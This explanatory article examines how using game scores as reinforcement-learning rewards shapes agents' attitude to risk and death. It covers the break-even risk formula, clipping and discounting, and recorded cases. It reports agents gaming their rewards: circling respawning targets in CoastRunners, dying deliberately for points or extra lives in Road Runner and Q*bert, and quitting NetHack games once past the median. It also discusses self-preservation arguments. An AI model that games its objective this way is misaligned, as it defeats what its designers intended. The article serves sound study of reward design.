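# Using game score as a reinforcement-learning reward: how proxy rewards lead agents to neglect risk

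## Game scores, rewards and what it means for an agent to die

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Video games have long been a standard testing ground for the method, and in much of that work the reward is the increase in the game's score, so a gain of ten points gives a reward of ten. An agent trained this way can become very good at collecting points and still run its character into dangers that most human players would avoid.

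### One game, step by step

In the Atari 2600 version of Space Invaders, the player moves a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of descending aliens. According to the Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders* page, which documents the game as a learning environment, the agent has six actions: do nothing, fire, move left, move right, and move either way while firing. The game ends when the player loses all their lives to enemy fire or when the invaders reach the earth. The player earns points by hitting enemies. Arcade History's *Space Invaders [Model CX2632]* lists 5 points for an invader in the first row and 5 more for each row behind it, up to 30 in the sixth. A full set is worth 630 points, and the command ship that occasionally crosses the top of the screen is worth 200.

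The state is the situation at one moment: the positions of the cannon, the invaders and the shots, and the number of lives left. The agent usually gets only the last few screen images rather than the full state. After the agent picks an action, the game moves to a new state. The reward function, the rule that assigns a number to what just happened, then gives the change in score as the reward. Shooting a back-row invader earns 30, and moving left earns 0. Losing the cannon to an enemy shot also earns 0, because the score doesn't change.

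The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. At the start of training the policy is close to random, and training changes it bit by bit. One play of the game, from the reset to the end, is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Most methods shrink later rewards before adding them up. They multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that researchers write as γ, once for every step of delay, so that the return from time *t* onwards is

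$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

until the episode ends. A common setting for Atari games is γ = 0.99. That looks mild, but an agent typically makes fifteen decisions per second of play, and the shrinking compounds. Points that lie twelve seconds away count for about a sixth of their face value. A command ship that the agent could hit in twelve seconds' time therefore adds about 33 points to the return, hardly more than a back-row invader that it can hit now. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, called agents with this setting fairly myopic, since they optimise only for rewards within the next dozen seconds or so.

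The value of a state is the average return the agent can expect from there onwards. The value is high when thirty invaders are near the top of the screen and the agent has lives in reserve, but low when the invaders are just above the ground, because the game will probably end before the cannon can hit many of them. The best policy, in the technical sense, is the one with the highest value, so a policy is always best for a particular reward function and discount factor.

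### Why the score became the reward

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave this practice its lasting form. It introduced software that connects learning programs to an emulator of the Atari console. The software turns each game into a reinforcement-learning problem by extracting the accumulated score and whether the game has ended. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next.

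Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general competence, and they distrusted tests that researchers had designed for their own methods. They wanted varied, interesting problems created by an independent party, to avoid experimenter bias. The Atari 2600 had over 500 games, and most already had a score built in by their makers, so researchers didn't have to invent a reward for each game and couldn't adjust one to favor an algorithm. The team tuned its agents on five games and tested them on fifty others.

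How often a game awards points also mattered. A policy that starts out random learns nothing from a goal it never reaches by accident, whereas random firing in Space Invaders soon hits something. Methods that had done well on other Atari games failed to learn Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps where points are rare. A score reward can also produce extreme caution when most points are losses. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best-scoring policy in their learning tests was to take no action at all, which amounts to not playing and so never losing a point. A score reward therefore favours whatever behaviour scores best, whether that is risky or very cautious.

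The approach spread after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on seven Atari games using only screen images and the score. With the same network design and settings for every game, they beat all earlier methods on six games and an expert human on three. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, described the Atari benchmark as increasingly "saturated", meaning that further gains are hard to find. Researchers still use score as a reward in other games. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, trained two language models to play the dungeon game NetHack, using the change in score as the reward.

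All of these researchers knew that points were a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that a designer uses in place of what they really want. An agent can earn a high proxy reward without doing what the designer wants. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot whose owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. If the reward function counts only visible clutter, the robot may learn to hide things in the wrong cupboards. Game scores have the same weakness. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warned that in some games an agent can maximise its score by circling through small rewards while ignoring what people would call the point of the game. This happened in the well-known case of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They still used score as their measure because everyone else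 did.

### Clipped rewards

In early deep Q-learning, Mnih and colleagues trained a network to estimate the return that would follow each available action. The network's errors grow with the size of the rewards, and Atari games differ enormously in how many points they award. To use the same learning rate for every game, Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward during training to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros unchanged. They acknowledged that this technique, called reward clipping, prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

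In Space Invaders, clipping reduces the rewards for the 200-point command ship and a 5-point front-row invader to 1, so an agent that learns from clipped rewards has no reason to run any extra risk for the ship. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that clipping makes the agent optimise how often it receives rewards instead of their sum. To test the effect, they removed the clipping and rescaled the network's learning targets automatically. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards had treated ghosts and pellets alike, though a single ghost can be worth as many as 1,600 points and a pellet only a few. With unclipped rewards, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more.

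In Time Pilot, a game of aerial combat, the result was reversed, and the agent with clipped rewards scored higher over a whole game. It ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer. The agent with unclipped rewards learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points at once and advances the game to the next level. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute the difference to the short horizon of the discount factor. Clipping can therefore make an agent more careful by accident, because it removes the extra reward for high-scoring targets. But it adds no penalty for death, since a step in which the cannon explodes earns 0 with or without clipping.

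Clipping and discounting also mean that agents are trained on a different quantity from the one researchers use to evaluate them. Published Atari results normally give the raw game score, which counts every point in full no matter when the agent earned it. Castro notes that most agents optimise a different objective, and asks researchers to report the discount factors used in both training and evaluation. An agent that dies early with a low score may still have done well on the clipped, discounted rewards it was trained on.

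### Three events that go by the name of dying

Game players use one word for several events, and they differ in what the player loses.

The mildest form of death is losing a life. In Space Invaders, enemy fire destroys the player's cannon, but a new one appears and the player keeps the score. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) describes the same thing in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A player who drops the ball loses a life but no progress, because the broken bricks stay gone.

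The game and the episode end when the agent loses its last life or, in Space Invaders, when the aliens land. The software then resets the console to the start of the game with a score of zero.

Death is permanent in games such as NetHack, where the player normally has one character with one life. To win NetHack, the player must descend through more than fifty dungeon levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back out. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), who turned the game into a training environment in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, report that an average successful run can take hundreds of thousands of turns and several days of play. One mistake can end a run, and the next attempt starts at the top of a freshly generated dungeon, so the player cannot retrace the old route. Küttler and colleagues forbid researchers to reload a saved game when testing a trained agent.

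Reinforcement learning treats losing a NetHack character after three days the same way as losing a game of Space Invaders after three minutes, though a person would find the first much worse. Both are terminal states, after which the episode can yield no more reward. In deep Q-learning, training after an ordinary step moves the network's estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. After a step that ends the episode, the target is the reward alone, with no added penalty. Dying therefore matters to the agent only through the points it would otherwise have gone on to collect, and losing a three-day character is worse only if that character would have earned more of them.

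Training continues after each of these events. The game supplies a new cannon, the software resets the console, or NetHack builds another dungeon, and the network keeps everything it has learned. (Some set-ups also end the training episode at each lost life, which has its own consequences.) The usual length of an Atari training run became 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. At five minutes a game, that is about 11,000 games, each ending in a game over. Dying is routine for a learning agent, and some deaths are useful, because an agent that has never been hit by an enemy shot has no data on what a shot does.

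Episodes can also end for reasons other than death. Cupiał and colleagues stopped their NetHack games after 5,000 steps, or after 150 steps without progress. Such limits save computing time, but they also reduce the future reward an agent can gain by surviving. A character in perfect health at step 5,000 earns no more after that than one about to starve.

### Who supplies the wish to survive

In NetHack, score is only loosely related to winning. Players earn points for descending deeper into the dungeon, killing monsters, collecting gold and learning what magical items do. Küttler and colleagues considered the score a sensible proxy for gradual progress, but probably not enough to train an agent that wins. Expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score low. Recorded wins range from the low hundreds of thousands of points to tens of millions, so the scores of two winning players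 can differ by a factor of a hundred.

A score that leaves out survival seldom misleads human players, because it is not their only guide. Roderick and colleagues remark that many people know that losing a life is bad the first time they play an Atari game. A game designer can count on this, so the score only has to rank players who are already trying to stay alive.

At the start of training, a neural network has no reason to keep its character alive unless the reward gives it one. Roderick and colleagues found it difficult to imagine a situation in which the best policy would be to lose a life. That is difficult for someone who wants to survive, but for an agent that adds up points, losing a life is the best policy whenever it earns more than playing on. The score favours survival indirectly, because a destroyed cannon can't earn any more points. How strongly it does so depends on how many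 points the rest of the game is likely to hold and how much the discount factor shrinks them.

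## How many points a life is worth to a score-maximising agent

An agent in Space Invaders has its cannon behind a shield. It can stay there, or it can slide out and hit a target worth *g* points, with a chance *p* that enemy fire destroys the cannon just afterwards. Let *V* be the value of playing on with the cannon intact and *W* the value of whatever follows its loss, both in points and both after discounting. Staying put is worth *V*. Sliding out is worth

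$$g + (1-p)V + pW,$$

which is more than *V* whenever

$$p < \frac{g}{V-W}.$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even risk, the largest chance of death that the gain justifies. The difference *V* − *W* is the number of points the agent loses by dying.

The comparison assumes that if the cannon survives, the agent is equally well placed whichever option it chose. It also assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome counts, as in standard training. Finally, it assumes that the agent keeps the points even if it dies. If the agent must survive to collect them, the break-even risk becomes *g*/(*V* − *W* + *g*), which is slightly lower when the prize is small.

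Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, published essentially this calculation as a test for reward functions. They compare a certain outcome with a gamble between a better outcome and a worse one, and solve for the odds at which both give the same return. In one of their examples, a game-playing agent can finish a level with a single action, or look for more points first and die if time runs out.

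They then ran the test on nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, with staying parked as the sure thing. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they agreed not to hold to the standards of real roads. Seven gave a higher return for driving halfway and crashing than for never setting off. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving scored better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American teenager. The designers presumably didn't want cars this dangerous, but a reward function sets an acceptable risk of disaster even if nobody calculates it.

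### A future less than seven seconds long

Suppose the agent earns 0.1 points per decision on average, say one point for every tenth decision, and could go on like that indefinitely. Then

$$V = 0.1 + 0.1\gamma + 0.1\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1-\gamma}.$$

With the usual discount factor of 0.99, *V* is 10. If death ends the episode, *W* is 0, so a score-maximising agent would accept up to a 10% risk of death to gain one point.

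Atari games run at 60 frames per second and the agent normally decides once every four frames, so ten decisions take two-thirds of a second. The agent can therefore accept a one-in-ten chance of losing the rest of the game in exchange for the points it would earn in two-thirds of a second of safe play. A gamble at exactly this break-even risk leaves the average return unchanged, so the agent can keep accepting gambles on the same terms. After seven gambles, it is more likely than not to have died, even though its expected return at the outset was no lower than if it had refused them all.

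The discount factor keeps the value of a life this low. A value of 10 is what the agent would collect in 100 decisions without discounting, and 100 decisions of four frames each last 6.7 seconds. The rest of the game is worth no more than that to the agent, however long it might go on. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) interprets γ as the probability at each step that the episode continues. On this reading, an agent with γ = 0.99 weighs future points as an undiscounted agent would if every decision carried an extra 1% chance of ending the game, on top of the real dangers. The agent is in effect planning for such a short game that a further risk of dying reduces the value of its life only slightly.

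Raising γ to 0.999 makes *V* 100, cuts the break-even risk for one point to 1%, and extends the horizon to a little over a minute. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) trained Atari agents with this setting in *Observe and Look Further*, but they had to change the learning method. As γ approaches 1, the values of neighbouring moments with no reward become almost equal, and a network that adjusts its estimate for one moment tends to shift its estimate for the next one too, which can make learning collapse. They added a term to the training objective that penalises such shifts.

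Many researchers still use the lower discount factor. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) uses 0.99 on all 49 of its Atari games. The horizon in seconds, and so the risk a point justifies, depends on how often the discount applies. *Physical Atari* (2026), which describes a platform for robots that play the games in real time, gives 0.99 per frame. At 60 frames per second, that is a horizon of 1.7 seconds. With the same rate of scoring, *V* falls to 2.5, so one point justifies a 40% risk. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), each decision lasts sixteen frames, so a horizon of 100 decisions is almost 27 seconds.

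### When another life follows

*W* is 0 only if the software marks the death as the end of the episode. Otherwise, *W* is the value of whatever comes next.

In a game with spare lives, play usually continues much as before after a death. If a new cannon appears after a pause of ten decisions, *W* is 10 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 9. A death then loses the agent only about one point, so a prize of one point justifies any risk short of certainty. Having one life fewer also means the game will end sooner, but this takes very little off *W* while the agent has lives in reserve, because at γ = 0.99, points thirty seconds away count for about 1% of their face value.

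*W* can also exceed *V*. In that case *V* − *W* is negative, and the formula no longer gives a limit because dying gains points even without a prize. For example, if the current position is worth 4 points and a new life is worth 9, dying gains 5. This can happen wherever death returns the player from a hard stretch to an easy, high-scoring one, as in the Atari game Road Runner.

Researchers can set *W* to 0 by counting each lost life as the end of an episode during training, even though the game continues, as Mnih's team did in later work on deep Q-learning. In the running example, this lowers the break-even risk for one point from 100% to 10%. That is a large improvement, but the agent can still lose at most *V* by dying. Roderick and colleagues therefore overstated the effect when they wrote that, since almost all Atari rewards are positive, the change in effect teaches the agent to avoid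 losing a life "at all costs".

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) instead removed the end-of-episode signal. Their agents received no score and were rewarded for errors in their own predictions of what would happen next, so unfamiliar situations gave the most reward. Without the signal, a game over just returned the agent to the opening screen. The agents had seen that screen so often that it gave little reward, so they learned to stay alive. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of bricks grows more intricate as the game goes on, while a game over brings back the same full wall.

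So *V* was larger than *W* without any penalty for dying, but only because of what these agents were rewarded for. If the reward were the score and the same signal were missing, *W* could easily be larger, because a full wall of bricks is worth more points than the last few bricks of an old one.

### Penalties and clipped prizes

The obvious correction is to subtract *c* points for each death. The gamble is then worth *pc* less, and the break-even risk becomes

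$$\frac{g}{V-W+c}.$$

Suppose a designer wants the agent to accept no more than a 0.1% risk of death for one point. With *V* = 10 and *W* = 0, the penalty has to be 990, or 99 times the value of everything else the agent can expect to earn. If the designer instead tries a penalty of 1 because one point seems like the natural unit, the risk the agent will accept falls only from 10% to 9.1%.

The table gives the break-even risk for a prize of one point under different penalties.

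| Death penalty | Game over, γ = 0.99 (*V* − *W* = 10) | Game over, γ = 0.999 (*V* − *W* = 100) | Spare life, γ = 0.99 (*V* − *W* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.99% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.91% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.91% | 0.5% | 0.99% |
| 990 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.1% |

A penalty has little effect until it is about as large as *V* − *W*. A penalty that works in a game where the future is worth 10 points will have almost no effect in a game where the future is worth 10,000, so no single penalty size suits every game.

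Reward clipping reduces a penalty of 990 to a penalty of 1, so unless the designer subtracts the penalty after clipping, the agent trains on the 9.1% version. Clipping also changes what the agent gains by taking a risk, because it makes all prizes equal.

In Space Invaders, a full set of 36 invaders is worth 630 points, or 17.5 each on average. If the agent hits one every ten decisions, it earns 1.75 points per decision, and at γ = 0.99 the discounted value of future play is 175 points. On the true score, a front-row invader at 5 points justifies a 2.9% risk of game over, and a back-row invader at 30 points justifies 17%. The command ship is worth 200 points, more than all future play, so an agent on its last cannon should shoot the ship even if doing so is certain to end the game. With clipped rewards, future play is worth 10 and each target is worth 1, so the break-even risk is 10% for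 every target, down from 100% for the ship and up from 2.9% for a front-row invader.

Clipping can help an agent score well. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games, and *Optimistic Policy Regularization* still clips rewards in training. For agents that train on full scores, the dominant method became target compression, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Pohlen and colleagues introduced the method, and the record-setting Atari agent Agent57 adopted it. The network learns a squashed version of each value, close to its square root, so large rewards stay larger than small ones.

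Pohlen and colleagues proved that compression leaves the best policy unchanged in games without chance. But when death is a matter of chance, the network averages compressed values, and this arithmetic alone makes the agent slightly risk-averse. With their formula, the break-even risk in the running example falls from 10% to about 7%.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the break-even risk, because *g*, *V* and *W* all scale by that number. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change how policies rank if all episodes have the same length, since every policy gains the same amount. But if the agent can end an episode, a positive constant rewards it for each extra step it stays alive, and a negative constant penalises it.

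At γ = 0.99, adding *k* to every reward raises *V* by 100*k* and leaves the value of a game over at 0. With *k* = 0.1, the running example's *V* goes from 10 to 20, and one point justifies a 5% risk instead of 10%. With *k* = −0.1, *V* is 0 and death costs nothing. With *k* = −0.2, *V* is −10, and the agent does best to die at once. The game awards the same points for the same feats in all three cases. (If a new life follows, *V* and *W* shift together and the constant largely cancels out.)

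*DERAIL* (2020) reduces this to a test with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or it can step into the third, which ends the episode. It should keep moving if every reward is +1 and leave immediately if every reward is −1. Burda and colleagues observed the same effect in real games. An agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive, and nothing on death, can reach a high score in Breakout without ever learning what the score is. With negative rewards, an agent will try to end the episode as quickly as it can.

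This mistake is easiest to make when a program rather than a person writes the reward function. Some methods infer rewards from demonstrations, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) found that these methods are biased because they implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends, while one of the common reward formulas produces only negative numbers and so can never reward the agent for surviving. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested an always-negative formula on tasks that could end in several ways, and the agent failed to learn them.

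Other methods fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of behaviours. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that adding a constant to one such function doesn't change how likely the choices are. The data therefore don't determine whether ending the episode is desirable. The paper suggests treating the end as an infinite run of further steps with zero reward, which provides a reference point for the constant.

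An incentive to end an episode early is sometimes useful. In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), agents in a landing task received only negative rewards because the end of an episode generally meant success. But when rewards mix positive and negative terms, it is hard to see at a glance whether their sum will encourage the agent to end the episode or prolong it. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) says earlier work hadn't stressed the danger enough.

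In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved the general result for AIXI and its relatives, idealised agents that choose the action with the highest expected reward. (AIXI can learn any computable environment, but no computer could run it.) They define death as the point where the environment stops sending the agent anything, and show that such an agent behaves exactly as if death led to a state with zero reward for ever. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if all rewards are zero or more, and seek it if all rewards are negative. Moving the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use a negative range as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable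 enough to find a way.

Both theorems concern an action that causes certain death and earns no points. They don't cover actions that carry a 10% risk of death or that earn points as the agent dies, and these cause most of the trouble in games. If playing on is worth *V* = 10 points and a fatal action earns 12, the fatal action is worth more to the agent, even if every reward in the game is positive.

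The agent has to estimate *p*, and Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it is following falls to zero in the long run, whatever the true risk. AIXI has only one life to learn from, and each time it survives a danger, it grows more confident that the world is safe. Only its own death could correct this estimate, and it can't learn from that. Atari agents avoid this problem because they keep training after they die.

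Changing only the value of the end state can substantially change an agent's behaviour. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) simulates an agent with a limited store of energy that roams a grid and acts to keep an expected cost low. The experiment tested three costs for dying. At the lowest, the agent sought death. At 100, it survived and still explored. At 1,382, the value derived from the agent's stated preferences, it lived far longer but kept to a much smaller part of the grid, and it behaved almost mechanically when its energy was low. These differences nearly vanished in versions of the agent that always took the action with the best estimate.

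### "Dead players score nothing"

A natural objection is that a dead player scores nothing, so an agent that maximises its score must value survival, and nothing should need to be added to the reward. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has long argued that goal-directed machines will protect themselves, makes this point about a chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): being turned off means playing no chess, so "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off".

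In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2019) formalise this idea, using Pac-Man as one example. They keep the rules of movement but replace the score with other reward functions, and consider which actions would then be best. If Pac-Man goes left, he dies and the game stays on its final screen for ever. If he goes another way, he can still reach thousands of different situations. Take any reward function that makes going left the best choice, and shuffle which situations carry which rewards. At least as many of the shuffled versions will favour staying alive as favour going left. In that sense, most reward functions favour survival, because a living player has more options.

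The theorem assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, with no discounting. It also concerns the best possible policy, which trained agents rarely reach. Most importantly, it compares dying now with not dying now, and does not establish whether a 10% risk of dying is worth a point. Thorstad (2026) similarly objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that arguments of this kind show that an agent has a use for something, but not how far it would go to get it.

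In terms of the break-even risk, the objection is that *V* − *W* is positive, which is often true. The difference is also large if the discount factor is close to 1, death ends the game, and points keep coming at a steady rate. With γ = 0.9999, the horizon in the running example is about eleven minutes, and one point justifies only a 0.1% risk of death. Such an agent will look careful even though its reward function has no penalty for dying.

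The protection weakens if any one of these conditions fails. A short horizon or a spare life makes death a small loss, as the earlier figures show. So does an uneven supply of points. Points may be plentiful now and scarce later, as with the command ship that is worth more than the rest of the game, or the game may be about to end. With γ = 0.99 and twenty decisions left before a time limit, *V* is 1.8 and gaining one point justifies a 55% risk of death. With ten decisions left, *V* is just under 1, and an agent that can tell how much time remains should take the point even if it is sure to die.

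*V* also depends on how well the agent plays. If an agent earns 0.02 points per decision instead of 0.1, its future is worth 2 points, and by its own estimates gaining a single point justifies a 50% risk of losing that future. Knox and colleagues noticed the same thing in driving, where the effect of a given collision penalty depends on how well the agent currently drives. A beginner dies early and often, so it has little to lose by dying, and it therefore has the least incentive to be careful at the stage of training when it is most likely to die.

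## Recorded cases, from arcade games to NetHack

The break-even risk describes an agent that has learned to maximise its score perfectly, which no trained agent has quite done. In the published cases, some agents ran into danger for points, others stayed fairly safe but ignored the purpose of the game, and several programs in a NetHack competition played so cautiously around monsters that their characters went hungry.

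### Targets that grow back

CoastRunners is a motorboat race, and most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But they earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for their speed or position. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company included the game in an internal set of tests because its researchers assumed that earning a high score would involve finishing the race.

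A reinforcement-learning agent trained on the score found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

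The agent mainly neglected the race, though the burning boat has made it a favourite example of recklessness. Fires and collisions can't have lost it many points, because it went on scoring afterwards. In the notation of the previous section, *V* − *W* for a crash was close to zero, so an agent that maximised its score had almost no reason to avoid one. Finishing would have lost it more, because a boat that has crossed the line can't hit any more targets. An agent that only counts points therefore has the same reason to avoid the finish as it has to avoid sinking.

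Dharna and colleagues argue that nobody could have found this fault by studying the reward function alone. Points for items along a path are a sensible way to draw a player along it, until the items respawn. With the targets laid out a little differently, or without the lagoon, the agent would probably not have gone round in circles. (They call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software for training agents on many kinds of game.)

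OpenAI suggested that an agent might learn some common sense by training on many similar games and inferring what players usually want. In the same post, OpenAI warned that such an agent could also learn to misjudge danger. Driving off the road carries little penalty in most racing games, so an agent trained on them might conclude that it matters just as little where the stakes are higher.

Dharna and colleagues report a similar loop from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which a separate learning agent controls each soldier of an army. The designers rewarded any damage to an enemy's hit points or shields, but units of the Protoss race regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that the agents spared enemies they could have killed, let their shields recover and then shot the shields down again. The agents neglected the goal of winning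 efficiently and accepted some danger, since an enemy left alive can shoot back.

In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs platforms to reach her joey at the top of the screen while monkeys throw apples at her. Punching a monkey earns points, and the monkeys keep coming. Agents trained on the score by deep reinforcement learning have stayed on the lower platforms and punched monkeys instead of climbing. Again, the agents mainly neglected the goal, though staying among the monkeys also exposed them to more apples.

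### Deaths that earn points

In Road Runner, the player collects birdseed for points while being chased by a coyote. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a public list of agents that met their objectives in unintended ways. One entry, credited to *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), describes an agent that killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. This is the case in which *W* exceeds *V*, and the agent gains by dying as long as it has a life to spare.

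Most deaths in Road Runner have a more ordinary cause. Saunders and colleagues tested whether a human overseer could keep an agent from ever making a fatal mistake while it learned. Because agents die routinely in training, the researchers had to set their own definition of a catastrophe, and they chose any death on the first level of Road Runner. An agent trained without oversight had more than ten thousand of these deaths, at a rate of one every 200 frames.

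An agent that dies this often is unlikely to be waiting for the end of the level. Saunders and colleagues write that the ordinary game gives agents an incentive to avoid these deaths, but that theirs never became good enough to learn to avoid them. Some deaths in Road Runner therefore gain points while others result from poor play, and a count of deaths can't separate the two.

Q\*bert offers a clearer example of an agent dying to gain points. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each one, and finishes the level when all of them have changed. Enemies chase the player, and jumping off the edge costs a life. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents with an evolution strategy, which plays the game with many slightly altered copies of a neural network and builds the next network from the copies that scored best. One of the resulting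 agents collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed, and the points for killing it were enough to earn an extra life. The agent kept repeating this.

The rule about extra lives explains the Q\*bert deaths. Each death earned a replacement life, so *W* was about as large as *V*, and the agent also gained the points for the enemy. It would be odd to call this neglect of danger, since the agent had learned the actual effect of dying on its score. A short horizon can't explain the deaths, because an evolution strategy of this kind compares networks by their score over a whole game, with no discounting. For the same reason, a discount factor closer to 1, which would make many short-sighted agents more cautious, would have changed nothing.

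### What a NetHack score leaves out

That trick does not work in NetHack, because a character has only one life. Points and victory are also less closely related than in any arcade game. To win, the player must carry the Amulet of Yendor back to the surface. The player must then cross the Elemental Planes to the Astral Plane, find the high altar of the character's own god and offer the Amulet there (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026, *Beating the frontier on NetHack*). Players call this ascending.

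*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) gives 12,200 as the lowest score with which a player can ascend, or win the game. The average across a sample of 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million. A character can therefore pass the minimum while still far from winning.

The first agents trained on this score died fairly deep in the dungeon, while their characters were still weak. In 2020, Küttler and colleagues trained a network on the score task with a human monk as its character. Over the last thousand games of training, the monk averaged 748 points and 932 turns per game. It reached dungeon level 5.4 on average, but its experience level, a measure of the character's strength, averaged only 3.2. Careful players usually build up a character before taking it that far down, because deeper levels hold more dangerous monsters.

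These agents had a reason to hurry, because each new level brings points at once and a character that dies on level 6 keeps the points for reaching it. Taking the stairs looks much like the gamble on the command ship in Space Invaders, described in the previous section. Lack of skill may also partly explain the early deaths, since a network that had never learned to fight well would have died early even if it had stayed on the upper levels.

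### The 2021 challenge and the middling game

A year later, the same score produced nearly the opposite behaviour. The NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, invited anyone to enter a program designed to win the game. Entrants could train a neural network, write the rules by hand or combine the two. Hambro and colleagues, who organised it, received 631 submissions over 144 days. Each program rotated through NetHack's character roles from game to game, so it had to play as both a sturdy Valkyrie and a Tourist who can barely fight.

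The organisers ranked entries by the number of games won, then by median score, then by mean score. No entry won a game, so the median decided the ranking. The median is the score that half of an agent's games exceed, so a few very high scores affect it much less than they affect the mean.

Suppose a character can stay upstairs and finish with 1,000 points for certain, or go down with a 40% chance of reaching 30,000 and a 60% chance of dying at 500. Going down gives an average of 12,300 points and a median of 500. A team ranked by its average should send every character down, while a team ranked by its median should keep them all upstairs. If the chance of success rises to 60%, the median for going down jumps to 30,000, even though 40% of characters still die at 500. Ranking by median is therefore not inherently cautious, because the median ignores how far the other scores fall above or below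 it.

To lift its median above a score *m*, a team has to get more than half of its games past *m*. In effect, it plays for a reward of 1 when a game passes *m* and 0 when it doesn't. Once a character is past *m*, the prize *g* in the break-even formula is zero, and no risk is worth taking. A character still short of *m* can lose only its chance of getting there. If it is starving and has only a 10% chance of reaching *m* by careful play, it should accept a gamble that kills it 80% of the time and gets it past *m* the other 20%.

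Under this rule, a team's rank did not improve when strong roles such as the Valkyrie and the Samurai scored far above the median, but it did when a weak Healer or Wizard rose above it. Hambro and colleagues write that the ranking pushed teams to concentrate on their below-average characters. One team, Kakao Brain, trained a separate agent with its own extra rewards for each of five roles (Healer, Ranger, Rogue, Tourist and Wizard) and used a single agent for all the others.

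Some programs also quit games while their characters were still alive. In the final test, an agent had to play 4,096 games within a day, so continuing with a character that had already passed the target score only used up time. The best hand-written program quit 34% of its games, the second-best hand-written program quit 44%, and the best entry in the neural track quit 46%. Hambro and colleagues single out the last two as showing signs of stopping early once they had enough points. A player hoping to ascend would not abandon a living character that might have progressed further.

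The winning program, AutoAscend, set a record for the NetHack Learning Environment with a median of 5,300 points. Hambro and colleagues call this only just above a beginner's score. One in twenty of its games as a Valkyrie scored more than 30,000 points, and a similar share reached dungeon level 10, but none came close to the Amulet.

### Safe from monsters, short of food

Several entries kept their characters on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are weakest. In at least two neural-track entries, characters seem to have gone below the first level only by accident, when a trap teleported them or they fell through a hole.

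The top levels are safe but have little food, and a character that doesn't explore runs out of it. Hunger's role is easy to miss in NetHack's records because they list both a killer and a circumstance for each death. Starvation was the named killer in only 5% of AutoAscend's games, but 32% ended while its character was unconscious from hunger, with the death attributed to whatever monster came along, perhaps a jackal or a giant bat. The same happened in 29% of the third-best hand-written program's games. The third neural entry lost 6% of its games to starvation and another 6% to eating something rotten.

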